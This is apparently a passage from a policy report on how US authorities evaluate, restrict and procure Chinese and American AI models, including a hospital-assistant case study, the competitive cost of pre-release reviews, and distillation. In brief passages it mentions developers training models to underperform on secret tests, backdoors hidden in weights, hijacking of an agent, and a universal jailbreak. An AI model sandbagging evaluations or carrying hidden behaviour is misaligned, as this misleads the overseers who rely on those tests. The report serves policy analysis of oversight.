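A disclosure standard would probably be voluntary unless Congress or a large buyer made it a condition of sale. The Federal Trade Commission can already act against companies that deceive customers about their products, but a supplier that says nothing about its base model is harder to pursue than one that lies. Some suppliers won't know what their base model is, because they bought it from a company that had renamed it.

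Investigators who have both sets of weights can sometimes tell that WardNote came from Qwen, because further training usually changes most of a model's weights only slightly. They can't make this comparison if the supplier keeps its weights private. It also fails if the supplier trained a new model on Qwen's answers, because the two models would then have no weights in common. Disclosure is therefore useful mainly with honest suppliers, and it does nothing about a criminal who uses Qwen directly.

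### Putting duties on hosts

Remler recommends that the Commerce Department set security-testing practices for cloud companies that offer models from "untrusted third parties". These would be guidelines, and making them binding would require a new law or regulation.

How much a host could do about WardNote depends on what the supplier rents. If the supplier uses a ready-made Qwen service run by an American cloud company, that company knows which model is involved and who its customers are. It could test the model for hijacking, filter suspicious instructions and pass on CAISI's warning within hours. But if the supplier rents only processors and loads its own files, the cloud company may not know that the files contain a language model, and it would miss a renamed copy even if nobody was trying to hide it.

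### Barring government purchases

The United States has gone furthest in its role as a buyer, starting with restrictions on government devices. Texas barred DeepSeek from state-issued devices in January 2025, and New York and Virginia followed in February. Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025) called the pace remarkable and compared the concerns to those behind the federal purchasing ban on Huawei. On 7 February, two House members introduced a bill to bar DeepSeek from federal devices.

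Section 1532 of the defence act Congress passed in December 2025 bars the Defense Department from using or acquiring AI from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or from DeepSeek or its parent High Flyer, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. The law firm Freshfields notes that contractors may not use such AI in defence or intelligence work either, and need to investigate who developed and owns the AI they use. The defence secretary can grant case-by-case waivers for purposes such as research, testing and counterterrorism, according to WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025).

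The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) then ordered civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove those they have, according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026). The order, dated 24 July, also covers other companies' products built with DeepSeek's technology. Agencies with a "compelling justification" had 60 days to ask CISA for an exception. The order became public only 87 days after its date, according to EconoTimes' *DHS Files DeepSeek Order Notice 87 Days After Its Listed Release Date* (2026). If the 60 days ran from 24 July, they ended about four weeks before suppliers could read the order.

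The table separates the restrictions in force from the proposals.

| Measure | Status | Whom it binds | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| State device bans | In force since early 2025 in several states | State employees and agencies | DeepSeek and other named Chinese apps |
| Section 1532 of the 2026 defence act | Law since December 2025 | Defense Department and its contractors | AI from DeepSeek, High Flyer and four countries |
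| Pentagon list of Chinese military companies | Contract ban in force since 30 June 2026 | Defense Department | Direct contracts with listed companies, including Alibaba and Baidu |
| DHS order 2026-01 | Issued July 2026 | Civilian agencies and, on covered contracts, their contractors | DeepSeek and products built with its technology |
| No Adversarial AI Act | Bill | Federal agencies | All models from foreign adversaries |
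| China FIREWALL Act | Bill, introduced October 2026 | Federal agencies | Models from "foreign entities of concern" and software that relies on them |
| Section 1651 of the Senate's 2027 defence bill | Proposal as of mid-October 2026 | Defense Department | Models from ten named Chinese developers, and models derived from them |
| House committees' purchasing bar | Recommendation | Federal agencies and contractors | Chinese-developed models, with a narrow waiver |

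Tech Times' *Pentagon Bans Alibaba, Baidu, BYD From Defense Contracts June 30* (2026) reports the contract ban in the third row and Alibaba's denial that it has military ties. By mid-October, the House had passed its version of the 2027 defence bill and a Senate committee had approved another, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026). Zhou describes the FIREWALL Act and section 1651. The No Adversarial AI Act is a proposal from John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China and promoted the act in the committee's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026).

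WardNote's four customers fall under different rules. Section 1532 probably bars the military hospital from using WardNote because Alibaba is Chinese, though the supplier could argue that its own training made WardNote an American product. Section 1651 would settle the argument by naming Alibaba and covering derived models. The Pentagon's ban on direct contracts with Alibaba doesn't apply, because the supplier downloaded Qwen without a contract.

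The DHS order applies to the VA hospital, which is civilian, but it covers only DeepSeek, so the hospital can keep WardNote. If the supplier had built WardNote on a DeepSeek model, even one that was harder to hijack, the hospital would have to remove the product or obtain an exception. At the state university hospital, a ban that lists DeepSeek's app is unlikely to cover a product called WardNote. The private hospital can keep using WardNote because the DHS order does not apply to private businesses (The Korea Times, *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies*, 2026).

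CAISI's finding makes no difference to any of these outcomes, because the bans depend on who made the model. They are precautions against dangers that arise from a developer's position, such as hidden behaviour, data collection and dependence. Some of the reasons for them apply poorly to self-hosted models. DHS mostly cites DeepSeek's Chinese servers, its collection of personal data and flaws in its phone app, none of which affects a copy of the weights on an American server. The order's remaining reason is that the models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities", which is a reason to test them.

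Still, a government needs less evidence to refuse to buy a product than to forbid others from using it. It can choose another supplier, and the WTO's rule against discriminating between foreign and domestic services does not apply to government purchases. The purchasing law behind the DHS order is not limited to companies from rival countries. Inside Government Contracts reports that the first public order under it, in September 2025, concerned Acronis, a Swiss software company.

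Contractors do much of the enforcement themselves, because they risk a fraud case if they knowingly give the government false information about their products. But renamed models get past a contractor that doesn't know what its suppliers used. Section 1651's broad definition, which includes distillation, is meant to prevent this. Under it, an American model trained mainly on Qwen's answers could count as Chinese without containing any of Alibaba's weights, and the contractor might have no way to find out.

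A better purchasing rule would use test results too. Agencies could require every supplier to show how well its finished product resists hijacking. WardNote and a competitor built on an American model would then both have to pass the tests at both federal hospitals.

### Limiting use in critical infrastructure

Another recommendation from the House committees would cover the private hospital. According to Bot Mutiny, the committees want to bar Chinese-developed models from "high-risk critical infrastructure functions". The federal government counts health care as critical infrastructure, along with energy, water and banking.

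Such a limit would address hijacking, hidden behaviour and dependence where a failure could hurt many people. It would not stop a foreign attacker from using Qwen against the same hospital. Its effect on WardNote would depend on the definition of a high-risk function. Drafting a letter for a doctor to check seems less risky than setting a drug dose, but WardNote also sends email and has access to patients' records. If the supplier limited WardNote to drafting letters and staff sent them, much of the danger would disappear whichever model it used.

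Enforcement would be divided among agencies. The Food and Drug Administration supervises some medical software, other agencies supervise power companies and banks, and CISA mostly advises private operators. Each regulator would need to know which models were in use, and a hospital wouldn't know to remove a Qwen model that its supplier's supplier had renamed. The limit would therefore depend on suppliers disclosing which models their products use.

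For these functions, it makes sense to require every model to pass a hijacking test, and to add the deeper search for hidden behaviour if a hostile state could compel the developer. A review based only on the developer's country could allow an easily hijacked American model to run in an intensive care unit.

### Banning a model from the market

As of mid-October, the United States had no broad commercial ban on Chinese open-weight models, according to Zhou. The Commerce Department could try to impose one using powers from a 2019 executive order. Those powers let it block transactions involving information technology from companies under a foreign adversary's jurisdiction, or attach conditions to them, if it finds an unacceptable risk. It used them in 2024 to ban sales of the Russian company Kaspersky's antivirus software, and in January 2025 to restrict Chinese and Russian technology in internet-connected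 cars.

These powers work well against a company that has to keep selling or servicing its product. Kaspersky's antivirus software became much less useful when the department barred the company from sending updates to American customers. A downloaded Qwen model keeps working without any contact with Alibaba. The department could order American sharing sites and cloud companies to stop offering the model, but copies would remain on private machines and foreign sites.

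A ban might also fail in court. The 2019 order relies on an emergency-powers law that does not let the president restrict the import of "informational materials". Federal judges cited that exception in 2020 when they blocked restrictions on TikTok, but nobody knows whether a court would treat model weights the same way. Congress could pass a separate law, as it did for TikTok in 2024. The Supreme Court upheld that law in January 2025 largely because of the data a Chinese-controlled app could collect, which is a weak argument for banning model weights that users run on their own servers.

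Another bill concerns distillation. Bloomberg Government's *US House to Weigh Penalties on AI Model Copying by Chinese Firms* (2026) describes Representative Bill Huizenga's proposal, drafted by mid-April, to identify companies that copy American models and consider sanctions against them. The House Foreign Affairs Committee backed the bill unanimously later that month, according to PBS's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models*. The bill is meant to protect the American lead, not users of Chinese models. One possible penalty is placement on the Entity List, which limits what Americans may sell to a company but not what they may download from it. Zhipu was already on the list when it released GLM-5.3.

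If a ban covered Qwen, WardNote's honest supplier would have to rebuild its product, while a supplier that hid its base model might carry on. A criminal would keep using the model anyway. CAISI's hijacking result would not justify such a ban, because the supplier could fix most of the problem by limiting what WardNote may send. But proof of a deliberate backdoor would give officials good reason to ban the model and its derivatives from commercial products, whichever country it came from, because users could not trust the developer to remove the backdoor.

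### How far the comparison with Huawei goes

The House committees argue for acting now by comparing Chinese models to telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE. In 2012 the House intelligence committee warned that the equipment threatened American networks. Carriers, mostly small and rural, kept buying it because it was cheap and worked well. In 2020 Congress provided $1.9 billion to replace it, and in December 2024 it provided about $3 billion more.

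The comparison is right about how such technology spreads, since American companies are adopting Chinese models for the same reasons. The warnings have again come early. Gizmodo's *U.S. House Panel Says China’s DeepSeek AI Is a ‘Profound Threat’* reported in April 2025 that the China committee wanted to stop federal agencies and contractors from buying Chinese AI. The government has moved faster this time. A defence ban followed eight months later, and the DHS order came seven months after that. But like the early measures against Huawei, these do not restrict most private buyers.

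The comparison with Huawei is weaker after installation. A mobile network needs spare parts and software updates for years, so a carrier with Huawei equipment stays dependent on Huawei, and a manufacturer that can update a network might also be able to disrupt it. WardNote needs nothing more from Alibaba, and Alibaba cannot switch it off or alter it, but any backdoor already in the weights would remain.

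Replacing a model should also be cheaper, since it doesn't require sending crews up towers. According to Bot Mutiny, DoorDash told the committees that it could move most of its uses of Chinese models to other models almost immediately, and that replacing a model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months. A small medical supplier might need longer because it would have to test the new product with doctors, but that would still be a much smaller undertaking than a $5 billion national programme.

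AI models are harder to trace than Huawei equipment, as the House Homeland Security Committee and the China committee point out. An inspector can find a radio on a tower, but a company can adapt and rename a model and pass it on inside other products. Among early actions, the Huawei case therefore best supports having suppliers disclose which models they used while they still remember. The Ohio supplier could also keep its training letters and test cases in a form that works with other models. If CAISI later found something worse in Qwen, the supplier could then retrain WardNote on a different base model without starting again.

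## Estimating the effect on competition

Under the August framework, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google may have to wait for a government test before they launch a model, while Moonshot AI and Alibaba can launch when they like. How much this handicaps the American companies depends on how much of their lead the wait uses up, and on whether it drives customers to Chinese models.

### How much of the lead a review could take

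The executive order allows the government up to 30 days with a model. If American companies lead by L months, and an average month has 30.4 days, a full 30-day delay uses up this share of the lead:

30 / (30.4 × L)

The table applies the formula to three leads that CAISI's tests suggest.

| American lead | Chinese model and field | Share of the lead that 30 days uses up |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five fields combined | 12% |
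| 6 months | GLM-5.2, several fields combined | 16% |
| 4 months | GLM-5.2, hacking | 25% |

These shares are upper bounds on the effect of the 30 days on competition. The effect would be that large only if the developer would otherwise have launched on the day it handed over the model, and if the delay did nothing to slow Chinese companies.

Before a launch, a developer also has to arrange servers, write documentation and help early customers adapt their software. If this work takes 20 days and runs alongside a 30-day test, the test delays the launch by only 10 days. But the two may overlap less in practice. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reported that officials wanted models as close to launch-ready as possible, which would leave less work to do during the test. Employees would also have limited access to a model under review,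 making it harder for them to prepare its launch.

Chinese companies make some progress regardless of what American companies release. They do their own research and buy training data, including some from the United States. Bot Mutiny notes that the House committees cite a Forbes report that American data-labelling firms earn about $500 million a year from Chinese labs. But Chinese developers also learn from American models once they are on sale, so delaying an American launch also slows Chinese developers a little.

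Suppose that p of the 30 days overlap with other preparation, and that a fraction c of the remaining delay also holds back Chinese rivals. The lead then shrinks by

(30 − p) × (1 − c) days.

If p is 20 and c is 0.3, the loss is 7 days, or about 4% of a six-month lead. If p is 5 and c is 0.1, the loss is 22.5 days, or about 12%. Nobody outside the companies knows the true values of p and c, so these figures are only examples.

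The loss also doesn't grow with each new model. If every American launch comes 30 days late, each model arrives at most 30 days closer to its Chinese rival, because the developer can keep working on the next model during the review. But if a developer relies on its unreleased model to help build the next one, and the review keeps staff from using it, each review could delay the next model too. In that case, the limit on staff access might matter more than the launch delay.

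The partner stage that follows the 30 days has no time limit, and a long one could use up more of a lead. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 spent 13 days in its limited preview in the summer, which is 5% of an eight-month lead and 11% of a four-month one.

Better estimates would need five dates for each model: when the developer submitted it, when the developer had planned to launch it, when the test ended, when partners got access and when the public did. Developers have a reason to exaggerate how early they would have launched, so schedules written before the submission would be the best evidence of the planned launch date. The White House could publish the other dates without revealing any test results. Estimating c is harder. Researchers could check whether delays to American launches are followed by delays to Chinese ones, but there are too few launches for a precise answer.

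A developer that loses a month of its lead loses less than a month of sales, because many customers don't buy the newest model. Ramp, a company that handles business spending, tracks what its customers pay for AI. Nolan (2026), in *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses*, reported that Fable 5 accounted for 11.4% of those customers' spending on Anthropic's models, and GPT-5.6 Sol for 23% of their spending on OpenAI's. By these figures, delaying Fable by a month would have put at most about a ninth of Anthropic's sales to these customers that month at risk, and some of them would have bought an older Anthropic model instead. Both models were new at the time, so their shares may have risen since.

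### How much Americans use Chinese models

The House investigation gives the most detail about individual companies. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. The third company was Anysphere, whose Cursor has a model based on one from Moonshot.

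The committees call these companies "illustrative, not exhaustive". They began with Airbnb because its chief executive had said in October 2025 that the company was "relying a lot" on Qwen, according to the Washington Examiner's *House GOP launches investigation into Airbnb over use of Chinese AI models* (2026). The cases therefore show that some large American companies depend on Chinese models for routine work, but they don't show how many do.

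National usage figures are hard to collect because a company can use a downloaded model without telling or paying its maker. Airbnb and DoorDash told the committees that they had paid Chinese developers nothing. The committees also report that Chinese models made up 41% of the past year's downloads from the leading model-sharing site, but a download may come from abroad or from someone who tried the model once.

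Other measures count the tokens that models read and write. OpenRouter, a platform that gives developers access to hundreds of models through one connection, publishes such counts. eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026) cites a Bloomberg figure for American companies alone. Vercel runs a similar platform, and its *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026) and Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) report data from it.

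Token counts give the most weight to AI agents, which reread their earlier work at every step. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) found that the average agent request in October had 86,200 tokens, versus about 3,500 for a human request. A company that moves one busy agent to DeepSeek can therefore shift a large share of its tokens but a small share of its budget. Free offers also distort the counts. Sinolytics, a consultancy, linked a jump of about 150% in weekly tokens to free models from Tencent and Nvidia.

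Spending data show much less use of Chinese models. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026) counts businesses that pay a model-serving platform such as OpenRouter. This is a rough proxy for that use, since it includes firms that use a platform only for American models and leaves out firms that run Chinese models on their own servers. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026) estimates companies' use of open-source models as a whole. The report used a September survey of almost 400 decision-makers at American companies, according to 岳's *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元* (2026). Menlo has invested in Anthropic and OpenRouter.

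| Source | What it counts | Earlier figure | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| eWeek | Chinese models' share of American companies' tokens on OpenRouter | Under 10% in mid-2025 | About 60% in July 2026 |
| OpenRouter | Open-weight models' share of all its tokens, from any country | 31% in early December 2025 | 78% in late November 2026 |
| Vercel and Constellation Research | Open-weight models' share of tokens on Vercel's gateway | 11% in April 2026 | 62% on 22 August 2026 |
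| Ramp and Nolan | Share of AI-buying businesses that pay a model-serving platform | 4.5% in January 2026 | 6.1% in July 2026 |
| 岳, from Menlo | Open-source models' share of American companies' tokens | 11% in September 2025 | 19% in September 2026 |
| 岳, from Menlo | Open-source models' share of American companies' model spending | 6% in September 2025 | 4% in September 2026 |

In Menlo's figures, Chinese developers' models received 89% of open-source spending, with Moonshot's Kimi alone receiving 61%. Open-source models account for only 4% of what American companies spend on models, so the Chinese share of total spending is about 3.6%. Chinese models have a much larger share of use on a platform that suits people who compare prices, where they account for well over half the tokens.

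Price explains most of the gap between open-source models' share of tokens and their share of spending. 岳 gives average prices of $0.13 per million tokens for open-source models and $0.70 for closed ones. At those prices, open-source models with 19% of tokens should take about 4% of spending, which matches their actual share.

Companies that use many tokens can save a lot by switching to Chinese models. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *美国企业开源AI支出89%流向中国模型* (2026) describes Lindy, a San Francisco start-up with 25 employees, whose monthly bill for model access had exceeded its payroll. Lindy replaced Claude with DeepSeek-V4 in June and reported that its cost of running models fell by 95%, with the same success rate and slightly slower answers. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, made GLM-5.2 and Kimi K2.7 the default models for its engineers and cut its AI spending by almost half while its token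 use kept growing.

Other companies want a model they can alter. Thomson Reuters adapted Qwen into its own model for reviewing documents, a task for which it had previously used Claude, according to Nolan. Harvey, a legal technology company, trained Kimi K3 further and said the result beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on complex legal tasks. Harvey could not have altered those closed models as freely at any price. Companies can also alter American open-weight models, but the House committees say the best of these ranked tenth in a recent independent comparison, behind six Chinese models.

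### Whether the review caused any of this use

Most of the growth in Chinese models' use came before the White House showed companies the framework on 4 August. The Decoder's *Chinese AI models regularly pass 30 percent on OpenRouter* reports that Chinese models had over 30% of OpenRouter's traffic every week from 8 February. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reports that they led American models for the 30th week in a row in the week ending 22 November, so their lead began around the start of May. Even the chairmen behind the House investigation gave other reasons for the growth. In a 31 July letter to DoorDash, quoted in the House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI* (2026), they mentioned competitive abilities, lower costs and greater customisation.

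Open-weight models have kept gaining since August, but the review probably did little to help them. It would have helped only if customers noticed that a particular American model was late and moved their work because of it. The release of Kimi K3's weights and GLM-5.3 and a steep fall in prices over the same months could also explain the gains. Chinese models' share of OpenRouter's tokens fell from 55% in the first week of November to 53% in the third, when it should have risen if the review was pushing customers towards them.

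The US government's actions in June are a more plausible cause. In a letter described by Gioino, five Democratic senators argued that the suspension of Fable 5 and the limits on GPT-5.6 encouraged customers to move to foreign suppliers, since American models might become unavailable without notice. Sam Bresnick, the Georgetown researcher, agreed that unpredictable policy added to the shift but thought customers were moving mainly because of cost and the freedom to adapt a model.

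Ramp's data give the senators little support. The share of businesses paying Anthropic rose by 1.4 percentage points in June, when Fable was offline for more than half the month, and by another 1.1 points in July. Of the businesses that used model-serving platforms, 96.4% also paid OpenAI or Anthropic. A company could have kept its subscription while moving some work elsewhere, and Ramp's count of customers would not show that. But neither Lindy nor Coinbase appears to have blamed the government for its switch.

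A better test would use data on the customers most likely to care about a delay, such as security firms that need the strongest model available. If they moved more work to Chinese models while an American model was under review than at other times, the review would be a likely cause. Figures for all users mostly reflect routine work, which an older model can do.

### What the exemption encourages developers to do

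An American developer can avoid the review by publishing its model's weights. OpenAI and Anthropic would not give away their best models to save 30 days, because they would lose too much revenue. Fortune (2026) cites an analysis in which Anthropic had only about 12% of OpenRouter's tokens but roughly half of the spending. The exemption could matter more to a company that makes money in other ways and was already undecided about publishing, as Meta might be. It would then encourage that company to publish weights, which cannot be recalled after release.

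A developer could also try to stay below the threshold. If it does so by leaving material on cyberattacks out of the training data, as Moonshot AI did with Kimi K3.1 Pro, the public gains some safety but defenders lose a useful tool. If it trains the model to do badly on tests while keeping the ability, everyone is worse off. The American benchmarks are secret, which makes it hard to aim just below the threshold but also prevents an honest developer from knowing whether its model is close.

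Companies would gain little by launching abroad first. The order's 30 days run up to the first release to trusted partners, with no exception for partners abroad. The Commerce Department also used its export powers against Fable because foreigners could use it, so a company that launched overseas to avoid a review would risk the same treatment. A founder who dislikes the rules could set up the whole company abroad, but would give up easy access to American investors and customers to avoid a voluntary test.

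The stronger temptation may be to delay release. The review begins when a developer plans to release a model, so a company can use an unreleased one internally for months without submitting it. If employees lose access when the model is submitted, the company has a reason to finish its own research with it first. OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face involved an unreleased model, so a rule that encourages longer internal use could increase one of the dangers that made the review seem necessary.

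### American open-weight developers and smaller labs

Exemption from the 30-day test gives American makers of open-weight models a time advantage over OpenAI and Anthropic, but not over their Chinese rivals, who are also exempt. The advantage is also small compared with their other problems, and it won't close their gap in market share. Llama, Meta's open model and the most popular American one in Menlo's figures, took 7% of open-source spending, or about 0.3% of all spending on models.

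Some of these developers think the exemption could hurt them. Nolan reports a worry that customers will prefer closed models that seem "government-approved", and says companies working with open weights don't know whether they could submit a model voluntarily. Letting them volunteer would address both problems with little added burden. Nvidia could then submit a model to the same test as OpenAI's before publishing the weights, and a small lab could do so if a customer asked.

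Smaller labs are at a further disadvantage because they have not seen the rules. Only a handful of companies were present on 4 August, according to one of Nolan's sources, and the White House has since fought to keep the document private. Bot Mutiny reports that, in a public-records lawsuit by the Protect Democracy Project, the government withheld all 60 pages of records it found, including the seven-page framework, dated 31 July.

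Most small labs are far from the threshold and will never have to submit anything. The secrecy matters to a lab that might reach it in a year, because the lab can't tell investors how long a launch would take or how many engineers the tests would occupy. OpenAI could spare experts to answer questions in Washington about GPT-5.6. A company with 30 engineers would find that much harder.

The list of trusted partners could affect competition more than the test does. A security company that gets a new model weeks early can build products on it and find flaws before its competitors do. The order gives officials a say in who is on the list, so they would be favoring some customers over others as well as delaying developers. Publishing how they choose partners, and opening the list to small firms that meet the same security conditions, would reduce the harm without weakening the review.

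### What a review could add to sales, and what restrictions would cost

Open-weight developers fear that the review would give an advantage to the companies that go through it. A bank choosing between two similar models may prefer the one that government experts have tried to misuse. Early contact with the government can also save a company money, since fixing a weakness before launch costs less than having the product offline for 18 days. But Anthropic tested Fable with the government before launch, and it still went offline. A company also can't show customers a classified result, and the White House denies that it approves models. Any estimate of the effect on sales is a guess for now.

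Extending the review to Chinese models would do little harm to American users if it only briefly delayed new versions. DoorDash could keep running its current models for two more weeks. Banning the models would do much more harm. If Chinese models' share of the open-source tokens in Menlo's figures matches their 89% share of spending, they handle about 17% of all the tokens American companies use. Moving those tokens from models that charge $0.13 per million to ones that charge $0.70 would raise the companies' total bill for models by about 16%.

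That is probably too high as an average, since many companies would choose a cheap American model or use fewer tokens. But a few companies would suffer far more than the average. Lindy saved 95%, so going back would multiply its costs by 20. DoorDash and Airbnb would also have to test the replacements, and Harvey would have to retrain its legal model on a different base.

Chinese models may become more expensive even without American restrictions. Nolan cites a Reuters report that Moonshot AI was in early talks to let Microsoft, Amazon and Google host Kimi K3, and wanted up to 30% of the revenue. Such a deal would also give Moonshot business in the United States that it could lose, so it would have a commercial reason to cooperate if the cloud companies asked for a government test before offering a new version.

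### Copying and the timing of a review

Distillation complicates the claim that a review helps China catch up, because a company that copies American models also has to wait for their release. To distil a model, a developer sends it many questions, records the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The answers are especially useful if they include the reasoning, since the new model can then learn the steps as well as the result. Companies often legitimately distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions.

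On 8 September, three American agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accused Chinese companies of distilling competitors' models on an industrial scale. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. According to the agencies, these companies have extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

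The companies allegedly hid their activity by spreading their requests over many routes. They used the developers' own services, cloud companies, resellers that conceal their customers' identities, and a grey market of proxies known as "transfer stations". They also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams. When an American company blocked one route, software switched to another, and the copiers checked the quality of the answers in case the company had started sending bad ones. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* lists the recommended defences as better detection, changes to the answers that suspected copiers receive, and intelligence sharing between companies.

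The agencies call distillation the core of the Chinese companies' strategy and say it makes development much faster and cheaper, but they give no figure for the time saved in their summary. The volume of copied answers isn't enough to estimate their effect. Even 100 billion tokens would be less than 1% of the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek trained V3, but developers can use copied answers late in training, when a small number of good examples can change a model's behaviour a great deal.

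A pre-release review delays copying without making it harder. No customers have access to the model during the government's review, and Nolan reports that officials planned to keep it in a secure environment and log access in detail. The partner stage adds a few known users, whom the developer can watch more easily than the public. Copying can start once the model goes on general sale. If a Chinese company depended entirely on copying, a 30-day delay in the American launch would also delay that company's model by 30 days, so the gap would stay the same and c would be 1 in the earlier formula.

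The effect of a delay also depends on how quickly competitors can copy a model. In July the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot AI of trying to copy Fable. The Commerce Department had taken Fable offline from 12 to 30 June, and Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July. If Fable's answers went into Kimi K3, Moonshot must have either collected them before the suspension or collected and used them in the roughly two weeks after it. A month's delay would then hold back a copier by about a month, but wouldn't stop it from using the answers in its next model.

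Testing safeguards before launch might do more to slow copying in hacking, the area that worries the government most. A model that refuses to write attacks gives a copier fewer attacks to learn from. This would not stop a company that can develop the skill by itself, as Z.ai may be able to. Its GLM-5.3 roughly matched Mythos Preview at building attacks, and Anthropic had given Mythos Preview only to selected partners. Z.ai therefore probably did not get that ability mainly by copying Mythos Preview, though it could have learned from other American models. For hacking, then, c is probably well below 1, so delaying an American launch does reduce the lead.

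## Keeping the results credible

Companies such as Coinbase and DoorDash choose between American and Chinese models, so a government's test scores can affect sales as well as security. Suppose a Brazilian bank is considering GLM-5.2 and an American model, and trusts neither Washington nor Beijing. It would have good reason to believe CAISI's results if both models took the same tests, outsiders could check the method, CAISI published the results whichever model did better, and the testers had nothing to gain either way. CAISI's reports on Chinese models partly meet these conditions, but the August review of American models meets hardly any of them because so little about it is public.

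### Which results are public

CAISI publishes scores for American models as comparisons in its reports on Chinese ones. Its assessment of GLM-5.2, for example, includes scores for Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on the same nine ability tests. CAISI is not known to have published a separate report on any American model since it took that name in June 2025. Most of its work seems to stay private, since it had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, but in June Remler could find only three published assessments of Chinese models.

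American practice used to be more open. In late 2024, CAISI's predecessor and its British counterpart published joint pre-release tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. NIST still lists work of this kind on its website. So the government can publish results from pre-release tests of American models, at least once the models are on sale.

UK AISI now does more of this than CAISI. In April 2026 it reported that GPT-5.5 was the most capable model it had tested on individual hacking tasks. It also reported finding a universal jailbreak, one that works on many kinds of harmful request, after six hours of expert effort. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but UK AISI could not properly test the final version. The public therefore had to rely on OpenAI's claim that the fix worked.

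| | Chinese models that CAISI assesses | American models in the August review |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | Mostly public, with short descriptions of the private ones | Classified |
| Rule for choosing models | Public mandate to study China's frontier models | Unpublished framework with a classified threshold |
| Results | Public reports | None known to be public |
| Testers | CAISI, once jointly with UK AISI | Officials from several parts of the administration |

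Nobody outside the government can say whether it also runs the classified tests on Chinese models. The NSA could run them on a downloaded copy of Kimi K3 without telling anyone.

Even in its public reports, CAISI tests the two groups on the same questions under different conditions. It switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure ability but tested refusals on the versions on sale, while it ran GLM-5.2 from the bare weights both times. Each choice is sensible by itself, but together they make the American models look better, because the high ability score and the high refusal rate belong to different versions. CAISI discloses all this, but it could make the comparison fairer by adding ability scores for the American versions on sale and safeguard scores for GLM-5.2 on Z.ai's own service.

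### What the secrecy protects

There are good reasons to keep test questions secret. A developer that had the questions could train a model to hide its hacking skill or to pass a safeguards test without becoming safer. Attackers might also learn from detailed questions which methods worry the government.

That argument covers the benchmarks and perhaps the thresholds, which are classified. It doesn't cover the framework, which Constantin reported is unclassified but unpublished. In *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026), Fortune found it unclear whether the motive for withholding it was national security, a wish to avoid outside input or something else. The White House doesn't appear to have given a detailed public explanation since.

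People who disagree about how strictly to regulate AI have criticised the secrecy. Chris McGuire, the former Biden official, called it "baffling". Nolan quotes Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stricter rules, as saying that a rulebook known only to tech companies "doesn't work". She also quotes Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which generally favours lighter regulation, who called the arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Representative Lori Trahan wants a civilian agency to conduct the reviews in public and has co-sponsored a bipartisan bill, the FRONTIER Act, to put federal oversight under civilian leadership.

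The non-profit Protect Democracy sued on 1 September to obtain the framework. According to its *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026), it had asked four agencies on 7 August for the text, the list of participants and the legal authority, and requested a fast answer because models were already going through the review. Two weeks after the suit, the White House science office released 132 pages, almost entirely redacted. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, could learn little from them beyond the names of two officials involved. The two sides reached an agreement that month, but the National Cyber Director's office later declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

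The critics mainly fear favouritism. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) argues that the administration has a record of playing companies off against one another and doesn't deserve blind trust. The Center for American Progress imagines officials secretly giving the Republican National Committee early access to a new model before an election and refusing it to the Democrats. Neither organisation has shown that anything like this has happened. But as long as the rules and the list of partners stay secret, even an honest official can't prove that it hasn't.

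As a compromise, the White House could publish which kinds of model the review covers, who decides, how a developer can object and how officials choose trusted partners, but keep the exact threshold classified. Exam boards do much the same when they publish the syllabus, the marking rules and the appeals process but hide the questions until the day of the exam. CAISI already takes a similar approach with PortBench, publishing what the test measures and how CAISI scores it but not the tasks.

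Officials could also let outsiders check secret tests later. Before using a set of questions, they would publish a hash of the file containing them. Once the questions were too old to use, officials would release the file. Anyone could then compute the hash again and confirm that the testers hadn't swapped in different questions after seeing the scores. Questions that would help real attackers would have to stay secret, but officials could show those to an allied institute.

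### Criticism of CAISI's comparisons

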